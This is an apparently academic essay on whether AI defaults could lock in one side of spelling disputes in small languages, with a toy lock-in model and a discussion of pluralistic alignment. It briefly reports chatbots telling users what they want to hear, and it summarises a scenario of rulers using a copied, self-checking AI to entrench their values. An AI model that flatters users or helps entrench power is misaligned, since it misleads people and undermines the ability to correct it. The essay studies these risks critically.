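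Counting texts would do little to settle the Touo dispute, because the churches aren't arguing about which spelling is more common. Raz's test also gives different results for different people. Someone who only wants to send a readable message might do well to accept the chatbot's spelling, but someone who sees the other spelling as part of belonging to a church would not. Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, distinguishes institutions that perform a function from those that embody a group's identity, and holds them to different standards. A chatbot might meet the functional standard, but this would give members of the church that uses the other spelling no reason to let it represent them.

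The speech recogniser for Jalonke could well be a useful coordinator. Few people would have to give up a spelling they already use, and a shared one would make it easier to read one another's messages. But the recogniser can't be considered an expert on common usage, because hardly any exists, so its spelling would have to come from the primer or from the developers.

Speakers might also not realise that anyone had made a choice. Tyler Burge, criticising Lewis, imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and he thought their language was still conventional. Jalonke speakers who had seen only the recogniser's spelling could be in a similar position. Choosing a first spelling also looks like something a community should do for itself. If so, Raz's exception applies and the program has no authority, even if its spelling is excellent. Jalonke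 speakers might also ignore the program's spelling, as they ignored the primer's.

### Voices from nowhere and from somewhere

Linguists who study standard languages ask why a way of speaking sounds authoritative to people. Kathryn Woolard identifies two main sources of this authority in modern societies, anonymity and authenticity. In CaMP Anthropology's *Kit Woolard on her new book, Singular and Plural* (2017), she calls the appeal of the supposedly neutral "voice from nowhere" the authority of anonymity. The authority of authenticity belongs to a voice from somewhere, which people value because it expresses who a particular group of speakers are.

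Dominant languages mostly draw their authority from anonymity and minority languages from authenticity, but a language can move from one to the other. *Standardizing opinion* compares readers' letters to a Catalan-language newspaper in Barcelona with the edited versions it published. It argues that standardising the language, layout and signatures removed signs of the writers' identity and social position. The published letters seemed to come from one Catalan public. An autocorrecting keyboard could do something similar to a whole community's messages, without an editor reading them.

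AI systems can easily sound anonymous, because a chatbot doesn't come from any particular village and its usual style gives few hints about whose writing it learned from. But like a national standard, it is less neutral than it seems. Schneider notes that young male academics write the largest share of English Wikipedia, a common source of training text.

Chatbots also differ from institutions in who is accountable for what they say. Becker (2026) argues in *Truth, text, and technology* that institutions draw their authority from symbolic authors, such as the People or the State, and that democratically accountable interpreters speak for these authors. Few people who dislike a chatbot's spelling would know whom to hold accountable.

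Authenticity is much harder for an AI system to claim. Tampere University's *When AI Says ‘We’* describes asking ChatGPT for a grammar check and getting the correction "In English, we say it this way". The writer found the "we" uncanny because it implied that ChatGPT belonged to the community of English speakers. Schneider reports an interview with a Turkish speaker in Germany who thought Siri sounded unnatural in Turkish but fine in British English. "You are Apple, why are you speaking to me in Turkish?" he asked. He was one of only six people in the study, and better voices may have changed some minds since. But he objected to more than the quality of the voice, so a perfect accent might not remove his objection.

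AI systems most readily have the kind of authority that minority languages depend on least. A community can build its own system, as Te Hiku did for Māori, and speakers may well regard the result as authentic. Its authority then comes from the people who built it rather than from the software.

### The Royal Spanish Academy and Silicon Valley

The Royal Spanish Academy has told people how to write Spanish for three centuries. In *Language in the age of AI technology*, Erdocia, Schneider and Migge (2025) studied how it has responded to companies whose products now also influence the language. Their main text is a 24-page speech that the academy's president, Santiago Muñoz Machado, gave in 2023 to welcome Asunción Gómez Pérez, the first AI expert among its members. He was the first president in ninety years to give such a speech.

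Muñoz Machado called the academy's rules a kind of "soft law". The academy can't punish anyone, but people who want to seem literate follow its rules, and society rejects incorrect usage. This claim to authority depends on deference. It may well have worked on writers, but it doesn't work on companies, which can sell keyboards in Spain without the academy's approval. In 2021, Muñoz Machado said, "We have convinced humans how they should use Spanish based on our reputation," but he added that getting machines to follow the rules meant talking to their manufacturers.

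The academy's Muñoz Machado said that some keyboards' autocorrect ignores almost 20 percent of the words in the academy's dictionary, and that machines follow "the canon of Silicon Valley". He also warned that models could overrepresent the usage of some regions or programmers and produce "digital dialects", which might break up a language with almost 600 million speakers.

Erdocia and colleagues argue that the academy has changed how it justifies itself. In the past it hardly had to, and people treated its norms as a sign of education. Now it presents standard Spanish as a common good that belongs to its speakers, and itself as the defender of their rights, including the right to plain language. It calls for European regulation of AI. It also treats human Spanish as authentic and machine-generated Spanish as an outside influence.

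The academy also works with the companies it criticises. Through a project with the Spanish government, it offers them its dictionary data and text collections. It has agreements with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook meant to bring their products into line with its standards, and it plans to certify the quality of Spanish in digital systems.

Erdocia and colleagues are wary of this strategy because it strengthens Madrid's position over the academies of other Spanish-speaking countries, which are supposed to be its partners. They also note that the academy promotes a neutral Spanish that belongs to no particular country, which is rather like the machine-made Spanish it objects to. Their study analyses what the academy says, so it can't show whether the agreements have changed any product, or whether Spanish speakers share the academy's worries.

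## Can a default spelling become permanent, and would values behave the same way?

The Royal Spanish Academy can ask Google to add a missing word. Few small communities have that kind of access, so a default that favours one side of a spelling dispute might stay in their software for decades. If developers then train the next system on text the old one produced, the default could outlast the software it came from.

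Some philosophers worry that moral values could get stuck in a similar way, a problem they call value lock-in. Disputed spellings look like a small, observable example of the same process, but whether they are one depends partly on what "lock-in" means.

### What counts as lock-in

Value lock-in is a central worry of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he defined it as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, "persist for an extremely long time". Examples include the founding of a world government, or the rise of a dominant AI that carries out a fixed set of rules. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes the book's main metaphor for lock-in, which compares society to molten glass that people can still blow into many shapes but that may one day cool and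 set.

MacAskill has since found the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he writes that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can leave, but a ruling group could also keep its values for ever because it never wants to change them. He prefers the definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if people could not predict its long-run outcome before then, and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards.

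Lock-in differs from ordinary persistence. A spelling can last for centuries because people are content with it, even though they could easily change it. To be locked in, it must also have once had a real rival that now has little chance of coming back. By this definition *eggs* is probably locked in. Caxton couldn't tell in 1490 whether it would beat *eyren*, and today nobody expects *eyren* to return. Nobody minds, so lock-in isn't always bad.

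MacAskill is interested in effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future. No spelling comes close to that, so the useful question here is whether a default can make a norm very hard to change for several generations, which may be as long as a small language survives.

### The argument over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of a technology that became hard to replace. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that it had won through historical accident and two forces that kept it in place. One was a network effect, which makes something more useful to each person as more people use it. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew. The other was the switching cost, the time and money it takes to change. A skilled typist had to relearn almost everything to use another layout.

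David thought this had left the world with an inferior keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments with it. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the faster typing in those experiments made up for the retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. The ergonomic studies they cited found an advantage of 2 to 6 percent for Dvorak typists. Galbraith and Kay's *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025) still lists QWERTY's inefficiency among the misconceptions that David's article entrenched.

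The Economist's *QWERTY isn't evidence of 'lock-in' or path dependence* went further, arguing that retraining isn't worthwhile for anyone who already types on QWERTY, so the standard is efficient and the market hasn't failed. But this argument covers only people who have already learned to type. A child has nothing to unlearn and will still pick QWERTY, because nearly every keyboard they use will have it. A network effect can therefore keep a standard in place even for people with no switching costs, whether or not a better standard exists.

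*QWERTY in the Long Run* (Langlois 2009) explains that Liebowitz and Margolis reserve "third degree" path dependence, their strongest category, for outcomes that people regret and could somehow have avoided. This is a good test for default spellings too, though what people regret is different. *Botnen* takes no longer to type than *bunnen*, so a Norwegian who can no longer use it without a red line hasn't lost any efficiency. The complaint is that the software favoured other people's usage. Proving that one form is as good as the other, as Liebowitz and Margolis did for keyboards, doesn't answer that complaint. Whether anyone could have avoided the outcome depends on what the developer knew. A developer who had heard of the dispute before launch could at least have looked into offering both forms.

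Network effects between readers are fairly weak in spelling, because most people can read a form they don't write. They are stronger in software, because every text in a given spelling gives developers more material for building tools that handle it well, which makes that spelling easier to write. The burden of switching falls mainly on institutions, as Schleswig-Holstein's schools found after the spelling referendum.

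### A model of a shrinking spelling

A simple model illustrates how these forces could gradually reduce the use of a minority spelling. Its numbers don't come from any real language.

Suppose a community produces a new batch of text each round, where a round could be a year or the time between two versions of a chatbot. A share s of each batch comes from software that always writes spelling A. People write the rest, using spellings A and B in the same proportions as in the previous batch. If B's share is b in one round, it is (1−s)b in the next.

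With s = 0.1, B falls from 30 percent to 27 percent after one round, about 10 percent after ten rounds and less than 4 percent after twenty. This happens even though nobody in the model prefers A, because people copy what they read and a tenth of what they read never contains B. B never quite reaches zero in the formula, but in a real community with a few dozen writers it would reach zero when the last of them stopped using it. Nobody would then have any B to copy, so it wouldn't come back even if the software disappeared.

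Now suppose that a fraction c of the human writers always choose B, whatever they read. B's share in the next round is then

(1−s) × (c + (1−c)b)

and it eventually settles at

(1−s)c / (1 − (1−s)(1−c)).

With s = 0.1 and c = 0.05, B settles at about 31 percent, slightly above where it started. So 5 percent of the writers can keep B in nearly a third of the text.

This works because most writers in the model only copy. The exceptions are the software, which supplies 10 percent of all text and always uses A, and the committed writers, who supply 4.5 percent and always use B. Everyone else ends up using B 31 percent of the time, which is its share of the text from those two sources (4.5 parts out of 14.5).

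| B's eventual share | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10% | 8% | 31% | 47% |
| s = 30% | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| s = 50% | 1% | 5% | 9% |

A committed minority therefore has a lot of influence when machines write little, but loses much of it as they write more. If 5 percent of writers are committed to B and the machines' share of the text, s, rises from 10 to 30 percent, B's share falls from 31 to 10 percent. To keep B at 31 percent, about 19 percent of all writers would need to be committed to it.

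The model favors B too much in one respect. It gives A no committed writers, so without software B would slowly take over completely. If 5 percent of writers always choose A and another 5 percent always choose B, B settles at half of the text without software, at 24 percent with s = 0.1, and at 9 percent with s = 0.3. The software acts like additional writers who always choose A.

As long as some writers are committed to B, its starting share doesn't affect where it ends up, and it recovers if s falls. B can be rare for a long time and still return, as the *ai* column of Inuktitut syllabics did after about a quarter of a century. B is locked out when c reaches zero. In a language with 200 regular writers, a committed 5 percent is ten people. They may die or give up, and learners who have hardly ever seen B are unlikely to replace them. Software can also reduce c directly, for example if a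 keyboard changes B to A so persistently that even determined writers stop changing it back.

The assumption that the software always writes A is realistic for a program that always picks the most likely form. A program that reproduced the mix of forms in its training text would be one more copier, and s would be zero however much it wrote. The danger therefore comes from a large volume of text written by a system with a fixed preference. Small communities also face a risk that the model leaves out, because when only a few people write, a rare form can disappear by chance, even without software.

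### Wikipedias that machines wrote

Wikipedia is a good place to look for machine-translated text in small languages, because it is often among their largest collections of free text. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the Inuktitut edition and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences had portions produced this way.

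Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to its Wikipedia edition in two decades. Machine translators, and later AI tools, had repeatedly filled the site with nonsense, which the only active administrator had to find and delete. One argument for closing the site was that it could harm the language.

That risk is more likely to come through software than through people reading the site. Greenlanders speak the language every day, and a language secretariat with its own staff sets the spelling, so a site that few of them use is unlikely to change how they write. But Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, expects AI models for small languages to reflect whatever is in those languages' Wikipedias.

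People can fill a Wikipedia with bad text without AI. In August 2020 it came out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written nearly 23,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia, about a third of the site. A Quartz reporter described them as English "with a put-on Scottish accent". Scots speakers and other volunteers then reviewed the site and deleted most of those articles. The site had about 55,000 articles in 2018 and has about 34,000 now. Simpler programs can fill a Wikipedia with bad text too. Lsjbot, a bot that isn't a language model, wrote between 80 and 99 percent of the Wikipedia articles in Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines.

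Most of this bad text consists of errors, which speakers in any camp would reject. That made the Scots articles fairly easy to condemn once somebody looked. A machine-written article in correct Inuktitut that always used one side's spelling would be much less likely to attract attention, and volunteers would have no clear grounds for deleting it.

We also cannot use these percentages as values of s, because they count articles rather than words and leave out messages, schoolbooks and everything else people write. But they show that machine-written text can dominate a source that developers rely on.

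### From the web into the next model

Yiddish offers better evidence of what reaches a model. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examines the Yiddish part of mC4, a large collection of web pages in 101 languages that developers have used to train multilingual models. Of the pages in the Yiddish part, 42.2 percent came from known Yiddish sources, and 21.9 percent were in Hebrew. At least 29.8 percent appeared to be machine translations, often from websites that automatically generate versions in many languages. Excluding the Hebrew pages and a mixed remainder, about two in five pages appeared to be machine translations.

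The researchers also found that general-purpose models tend to write Yiddish that is too much like German and reads like a translation. We would expect this from models trained on machine-translated Yiddish, but these models also learned from a great deal of German, so the audit alone can't show how much of the problem comes from the machine-translated pages.

Katz and colleagues collected about 915 million words of better text for their own model. Nearly 80 percent came from more than 12,000 scanned books in the Yiddish Book Center's digital library, and the collection also included online forums where people write more freely than the standard allows. They trained an existing open model further on this text for about 207 hours on a single graphics processor. The resulting model did better on their tests than open models of similar size.

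A large printed record thus gives a language some protection, because software cannot change the text of a book from 1930. In terms of the model, developers can go back to a batch of text in which s was zero. Languages that people have only recently begun to write, such as Jalonke, have no such batch.

The tests that developers use could also become part of the loop. Some translation tests take their sentences from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the English sentences of one such test but replaced the human translations with GPT-4o-mini's. Most translation systems then scored higher, and their ranking could change. If Wikipedia's editors let machines translate their articles, a future test built from those articles could unintentionally give higher scores to systems whose output resembles those machine translations.

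Users who dislike one AI program's default could switch to a rival company's program, but it may have the same default. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, put the same 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, and the general pattern of their errors was very similar, probably because they learned from much the same text. However, the questions were about facts, such as whether a script runs from right to left, so rival models may disagree more about spelling.

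Editors can interrupt the loop. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own text or translate from other editions. Holwerda (2026) reports in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* that editors have also restricted some people who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding invented material in the results. Such rules need people to enforce them, and the Greenlandic edition had one person to do this.

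### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to study this kind of loop in values and beliefs. They suggest that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added confidence, and then learn from those users again, until the population settles on false beliefs that evidence can hardly shift. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

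In the mathematical model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making slightly inaccurate measurements. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, and people adjust their own estimates towards it. They mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source. Its answer already includes their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from the adjusted estimates, and the double-counting continues.

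The outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ₁) and how much each person trusts the AI (λ₂), where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. With N−1 people, the group is certain to end up confident in a wrong answer if

(N−1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

A group of 100 people crosses the threshold if both levels of trust are slightly above 0.1. If both are 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.25, and the group finds the right answer. Large groups don't automatically cross the threshold, because people may trust an answer less when it pools the views of millions of strangers. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

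Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarised those opinions and announced the result. On all four topics, the simulated people converged, usually near one extreme. But the researchers told them how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Language models playing people may also agree more readily than real people do.

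The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 chats between 167,062 users and various versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted the ideas in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related concepts, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be in the tree. They concentrated on concepts about morality, politics or religion. If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one.

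Diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned down at all three dates when the service switched versions, though some of the other measures were less clear for one of those dates. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

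Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and admit that they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for, which would change the ideas in their messages without changing their beliefs. The measure also picks up which subjects people raise rather than which side they take. A thousand users who discuss abortion and disagree about it would look less diverse than a thousand who mention unrelated moral topics in passing. A randomised experiment that gave some users altered answers over a long period would be a much better test.

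The threshold doesn't carry over directly to spelling, because no true spelling exists for people to get wrong, but the double-counting does. The Kurdish subtitle project settled some loanwords by choosing the most frequent form. If a future project does the same using web pages that chatbots wrote, it will treat an earlier program's default as evidence of what Kurdish writers prefer.

### Would values behave the same way?

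In one respect, values should be harder to lock in than spellings, because people have reasons for them. If *botnen* disappeared from all books and memories, nobody would work out from first principles that Norwegian ought to have it, but a person who had never met an opponent of slavery could still notice the suffering it causes and object. In the model's terms, c can rise from zero for a moral view but hardly ever for a lost spelling. This protection depends on people being in the habit of arguing about values, so it would weaken if most people took their moral questions to a few chatbots that gave much the same answer. The people or animals that a norm harms may also be unable to object.

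Spelling is much easier to observe than values. Norway's language council could test which spellings a program favors with a few dozen words. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts from conversations and still couldn't say whether anyone's values had changed. A chatbot's moral default may lie in which considerations it mentions first or leaves out, and a user who has never thought of an omitted consideration won't notice that it's missing. That makes lock-in more likely for values, since people seldom correct a default they don't notice. The Hawaiian glottal stop went unmarked for so long for a similar reason.

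People also use their values to judge whether to change those values, which makes lock-in more likely for values than for spellings. This seems to be the most serious difference between the two. Someone who writes *bunnen* may be happy for others to write *botnen*, and can judge fairly whether a program should accept it. With values, MacAskill's example is a person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and also to keep wanting it. Similarly, a society that has come to find a moral view disgusting has a reason not to bring it back, however easy that would be.

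On the other hand, people don't need to share most of their values, so they are under less pressure to drop a minority view, and lock-in is less likely. A town has to choose one spelling for a road sign, but a vegetarian and a butcher can live on the same street without agreeing about meat. Laws are an exception, because everyone in a country has to live under the same ones. A chatbot with millions of users could also create pressure towards one answer on questions where people can otherwise live with disagreement.

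The history of spelling doesn't fit MacAskill's pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" very well. Missionaries fixed the Hawaiian alphabet in 1826, and people reopened the question more than a century later. Schliesser calls the pattern contentious even for values. MacAskill could reply that future technology will remove what used to reopen such questions, mainly the deaths of powerful people and new generations who think differently.

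His most worrying scenarios also involve force, which has no real counterpart in the spelling cases. A dominant government could give an AI the task of enforcing a constitution, keep copies of the AI in several places, and use the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Rulers might not need a permanent system at first, because ten secure years could give them time to secure the next twenty, and those could give them time to secure forty more. A default spelling spreads because people copy it or don't bother to change it, and a determined minority can hold out. Governments and churches have sometimes killed such minorities. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

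## What can pluralistic alignment offer when a text needs one spelling?

A default is most likely to displace a rival spelling when software writes a lot of text and always uses the same form. Developers could avoid this through pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people whose values or norms differ, instead of one averaged user. Most research on it concerns opinions. A chatbot can describe four views of gun control in one answer, but it can't spell a word four ways and still produce an ordinary sentence.

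A hypothetical language has two orthographies, A and B. Seventy percent of schools use A and 30 percent use B, and parents can read both. A head teacher asks a chatbot for a notice saying that school will close at noon on Friday. The notice has 60 words, 20 of which have different spellings in A and B.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when someone asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 30 percent of that population would answer B, the model answers B in 30 percent of its replies.

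Overton pluralism suits questions about spelling. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. This test roughly separates contested spellings from errors. If someone asks how to spell the Kurmanji verb "to present", a good answer includes both *pêşkêşkirin* and *pêşkeşkirin*. For the word "I", it includes *ez* but not *es*. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that listing several answers can create a false balance between them, and suggest stating how much support each one has. A chatbot could add, for example, that about 70 percent of schools use one of the spellings.

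Chatbots have not been very good at representing the range of people's views on political and moral questions. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans for their views on some of 60 questions, then had them rate how well eight models' answers represented those views. The researchers grouped people by which of one another's statements they agreed with, and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. The models covered between 35 and 41 percent of the views on average. Only 69 percent of the views were covered by at least one of the eight models.

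Training can help a model cover more perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching more of the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating themselves. One model's average score rose from 27.2, when the researchers only asked it for several perspectives, to 46.7 after training. But another model wrote the reference list, and people only reviewed it, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that model. Spelling questions should be easier, because they often have only two or three reasonable answers and a language association could write the list.

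Chatbots also tend to tell people what they want to hear. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own belief. A teacher who asks "B is the right spelling, isn't it?" might learn less about A. But when the same teacher wants a notice in B, the chatbot should use B.

### By word, by notice or by school

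Overton pluralism doesn't help much with the notice. The chatbot could give both spellings of every disputed word, but the parents would then have to read 20 slashes in 60 words. It could also write the whole notice twice. The Cornish Language Partnership couldn't produce two versions of every document, but software can now produce a second one almost for free. But parents who can read both orthographies don't need two copies, and a sign over the school gate has no room for both versions.

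Chatbots may be better at explaining variety than at producing it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that alignment training takes much of the variety that was spread across a model's many answers and puts it into one longer answer. The study looked at content, but the same could happen with spelling. A chatbot might describe both orthographies fairly when asked, yet write every notice in A.

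Distributional pluralism sounds more promising because it would keep B in use, but the result depends on how much text each choice covers. If the model chooses a spelling separately for each of the 20 disputed words, a typical notice has 14 of them in A and 6 in B. The chance that all 20 are in A is 0.7 to the power of 20, or about one in 1,250, and the chance that all 20 are in B is practically zero. Across thousands of notices, the overall split would be very close to 70/30, but almost every notice would mix spellings in a way that no school does. Real chatbots are usually more consistent than this, though Norway's language council found them switching between permitted forms.

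The model could instead choose one orthography at random for each notice. Every notice would then look normal, and 30 percent would be in B. But the choice would not depend on which school had asked. A school that uses B and sends 40 notices a year would get about 28 of them in A. Sorensen and colleagues note that this kind of randomness is undesirable when someone needs tight control over what a model does, as a school does with its notices.

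The simplest solution is to let each school choose A or B in a setting. This is steerable pluralism.

| How the chatbot picks a spelling | Notices entirely in A | Notices entirely in B | Notices in the school's own orthography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| At random for each word | about 0.1% | almost none | under 0.1% |
| At random for each notice | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| By the school's setting | 70% | 30% | 100% |

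The 58 percent comes from adding the A schools that happen to get A (0.7 × 0.7) to the B schools that happen to get B (0.3 × 0.3). Choosing at random for each notice therefore matches the split between A and B schools exactly but suits fewer schools than always writing A. The table assumes that every school sets its preference and that the chatbot follows it, and neither is certain.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, describe a more extreme case. One group chooses an answer 80 percent of the time, and another group of equal size chooses it 20 percent of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences gets the overall figures exactly right but badly misrepresents both groups. They argue that anyone who calls a model pluralistic should state whose preferences it is supposed to match. A 70/30 split between two spellings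 among schools could be 95/5 among web pages and 10/90 in one valley.

So the level at which a system preserves variety matters. If it varies spelling from word to word, it can preserve the right proportions while producing texts that nobody would write. If it varies whole documents, each text follows an orthography that somebody uses. If it varies by writer or institution, each text also follows the orthography of the people it is for. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies a similar idea to organisations with different policies and classes it as a form of steerable pluralism.

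A random choice for each document is still useful when a text has no particular owner. A publisher who needs 100 short reading passages for learners could have 70 in A and 30 in B, and the learners would get used to both.

An orthography also often involves several choices at once. Five independent yes-or-no questions about spacing, accents and letters allow 32 combinations, of which people may use only four or five. A menu would work better if it offered the combinations people already write, because five separate switches would let a teacher create a spelling as odd as the word-by-word mixture.

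Religious law has a similar problem. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, which are recognised as equally valid, according to *IslamicMMLU* (2026). *SAHM* (2026), a test of AI systems on Islamic finance, found that schools of law disagreed significantly on 14.4 percent of its questions. For zakat, the alms that Muslims must pay, the figure was 22 percent, partly because the schools calculate it differently. Someone studying zakat may want to see all the methods, but a person calculating what they owe needs to follow one method throughout. Terms can also vary in meaning between schools. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) points out that *wajib* has a specific meaning in the Hanafi school but is equivalent to *fard*, another term for an obligation, in the others.

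On disputed questions, *SAHM* accepts any legitimate ruling. This is fair to each school, but a model could always give Hanafi rulings without losing marks for it. Similarly, a speech recogniser can always write *Black* without losing marks for it if the test also accepts *Blak*. The disagreement figures describe the questions, so they don't show which school's rulings models tend to give.

### Asking for the other spelling

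The school's setting works only if the chatbot writes in B when told to. Even in English, a model may not follow such an instruction. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, asked ten models to answer questions in about 50 words, first in "English" and then in "British English", and used a program to classify each answer as American or British. When asked for British English on formal questions, GPT-4o's share of answers classified as American fell from 79 to 45 percent, but that of StableLM 2, a small model from a British company, fell only from 74 to 70 percent.

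The program looks at short phrases as well as spelling, so it could still label an answer containing *colour* as American because of its wording. It was right about 93 percent of the time on news articles. Models newer than GPT-4o may also do better. But British English is one of the best-documented varieties in the world, and a developer who adds a menu option for B shouldn't assume that the option works.

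Examples may work better than a label. The head teacher could paste in last year's notices and ask for another in the same spelling. But Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot often makes it worse at picking up a new pattern from examples. They compared models before and after this training on tasks such as predicting one person's survey answers. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose significantly in 7. When they instead trained the original models on many sets of examples, each from a single source such as one person, the resulting models usually adapted about as well as the originals and sometimes better. The study did not test spelling, but its results suggest that developers could restore some of the flexibility that chatbots lose.

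### Tashlhiyt with the rules in the prompt

A developer could also give the model a full set of spelling rules. Monir and Baou (2026) tried this in *DATASHI* with Tashlhiyt, an Amazigh (Berber) language with several million speakers in southern Morocco. Morocco adopted the Tifinagh alphabet for Amazigh in 2003, but many people write in Latin or Arabic letters and spell as they like. In the DATASHI collection, the phrase for "at that moment" appears as *ghakudan*, *ghakudane*, *gha kudan* and *rakudan*.

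Thirty-four native speakers translated 5,000 English sentences into Tashlhiyt in their own spelling. Seven experts then rewrote 1,500 of these sentences in a standard Latin orthography. The researchers gave five language models the rules of this orthography and asked them to do the same rewriting, first without examples and then with examples from a separate set of 30 sentences. They measured the results by word error rate against the experts' version.

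| Model | Rules only | Rules and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Large | 58.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.4% | 56.8% |

At the best of these rates, a 60-word notice would have about 21 mistakes. Most might be small, since one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, and Gemini's sentences of about eight words differed from the experts' by fewer than four characters on average. Double consonants caused many of the mistakes. Some models also used letters outside the alphabet they had been given.

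These models are about a year old, and their successors are much stronger, so today's error rates are probably lower. The task was also harder than writing a notice from scratch, because the models first had to interpret informal spelling. Some required changes went beyond spelling. The experts replaced one regional verb ending with the standard one, so a model that kept the writer's ending got the word wrong. A high score therefore means matching one chosen standard, which is much more useful to a school that wants that standard than to a writer from the region.

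Written rules may help models least with scripts that are rare in their training data. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave models the complete grammar and vocabulary of newly invented languages. GPT-5 translated best into languages written in Latin letters, less well into Cyrillic, worse into Hebrew, and very badly into Hebrew with vowel marks. The models also did worse as the grammars and sentences got longer. The task was translation, so it doesn't isolate spelling, but pasting a 200-page spelling guide into a prompt is unlikely to solve the problem for a community with its own script.

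### Switching scripts inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can control its output more directly. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied languages written in two scripts, such as Hindi (Devanagari and Latin). They ran the same sentences through a model in both scripts and recorded what each attention head did. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers then copied the recordings from one run into the other to see which heads changed the script.

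In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, changing the script took only a few attention heads. When the researchers copied the activity of five heads at every step, the model switched from Latin letters to Devanagari on 100 percent of the test prompts. When they copied only the top three, it never switched. When they copied all five for only the first token, it switched 36 percent of the time. Switching from Devanagari to Latin was harder, and the same five heads did it on 77 percent of prompts.

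The model seems to default to Latin script. When the researchers turned off the ten most influential heads, a fifth of the outputs that should have been in Devanagari came out in Latin letters, and none changed from Latin to Devanagari.

They also tried a simpler method, adding the average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two scripts while the model was writing. Adding a moderate amount of it usually changed the script and largely kept the meaning. But this difference seems to represent whether text is in Latin script more than which particular script it uses. When the researchers applied it to languages normally written in Latin letters, some Polish text drifted towards Cyrillic and some French towards Arabic.

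This is encouraging for communities that disagree about scripts, such as writers of Kurmanji in Latin and Arabic letters. It is much weaker evidence about disputes within one script, such as *botnen* versus *bunnen*, because the study didn't test any. The study covered four open models. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't change its attention heads, so the company would have to build the switch.

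An old-fashioned converter may be more reliable for a notice that has to go out on Friday. The chatbot writes in the orthography it handles best, and the converter uses a table that speakers have checked to turn the text into the other one. This works only if the two orthographies correspond regularly, and it can be much easier in one direction. For example, Kurdish has a short vowel that is written only in the Latin script. A converter can easily delete it, but restoring it requires working out where it belongs.

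### Does each orthography need its own model?

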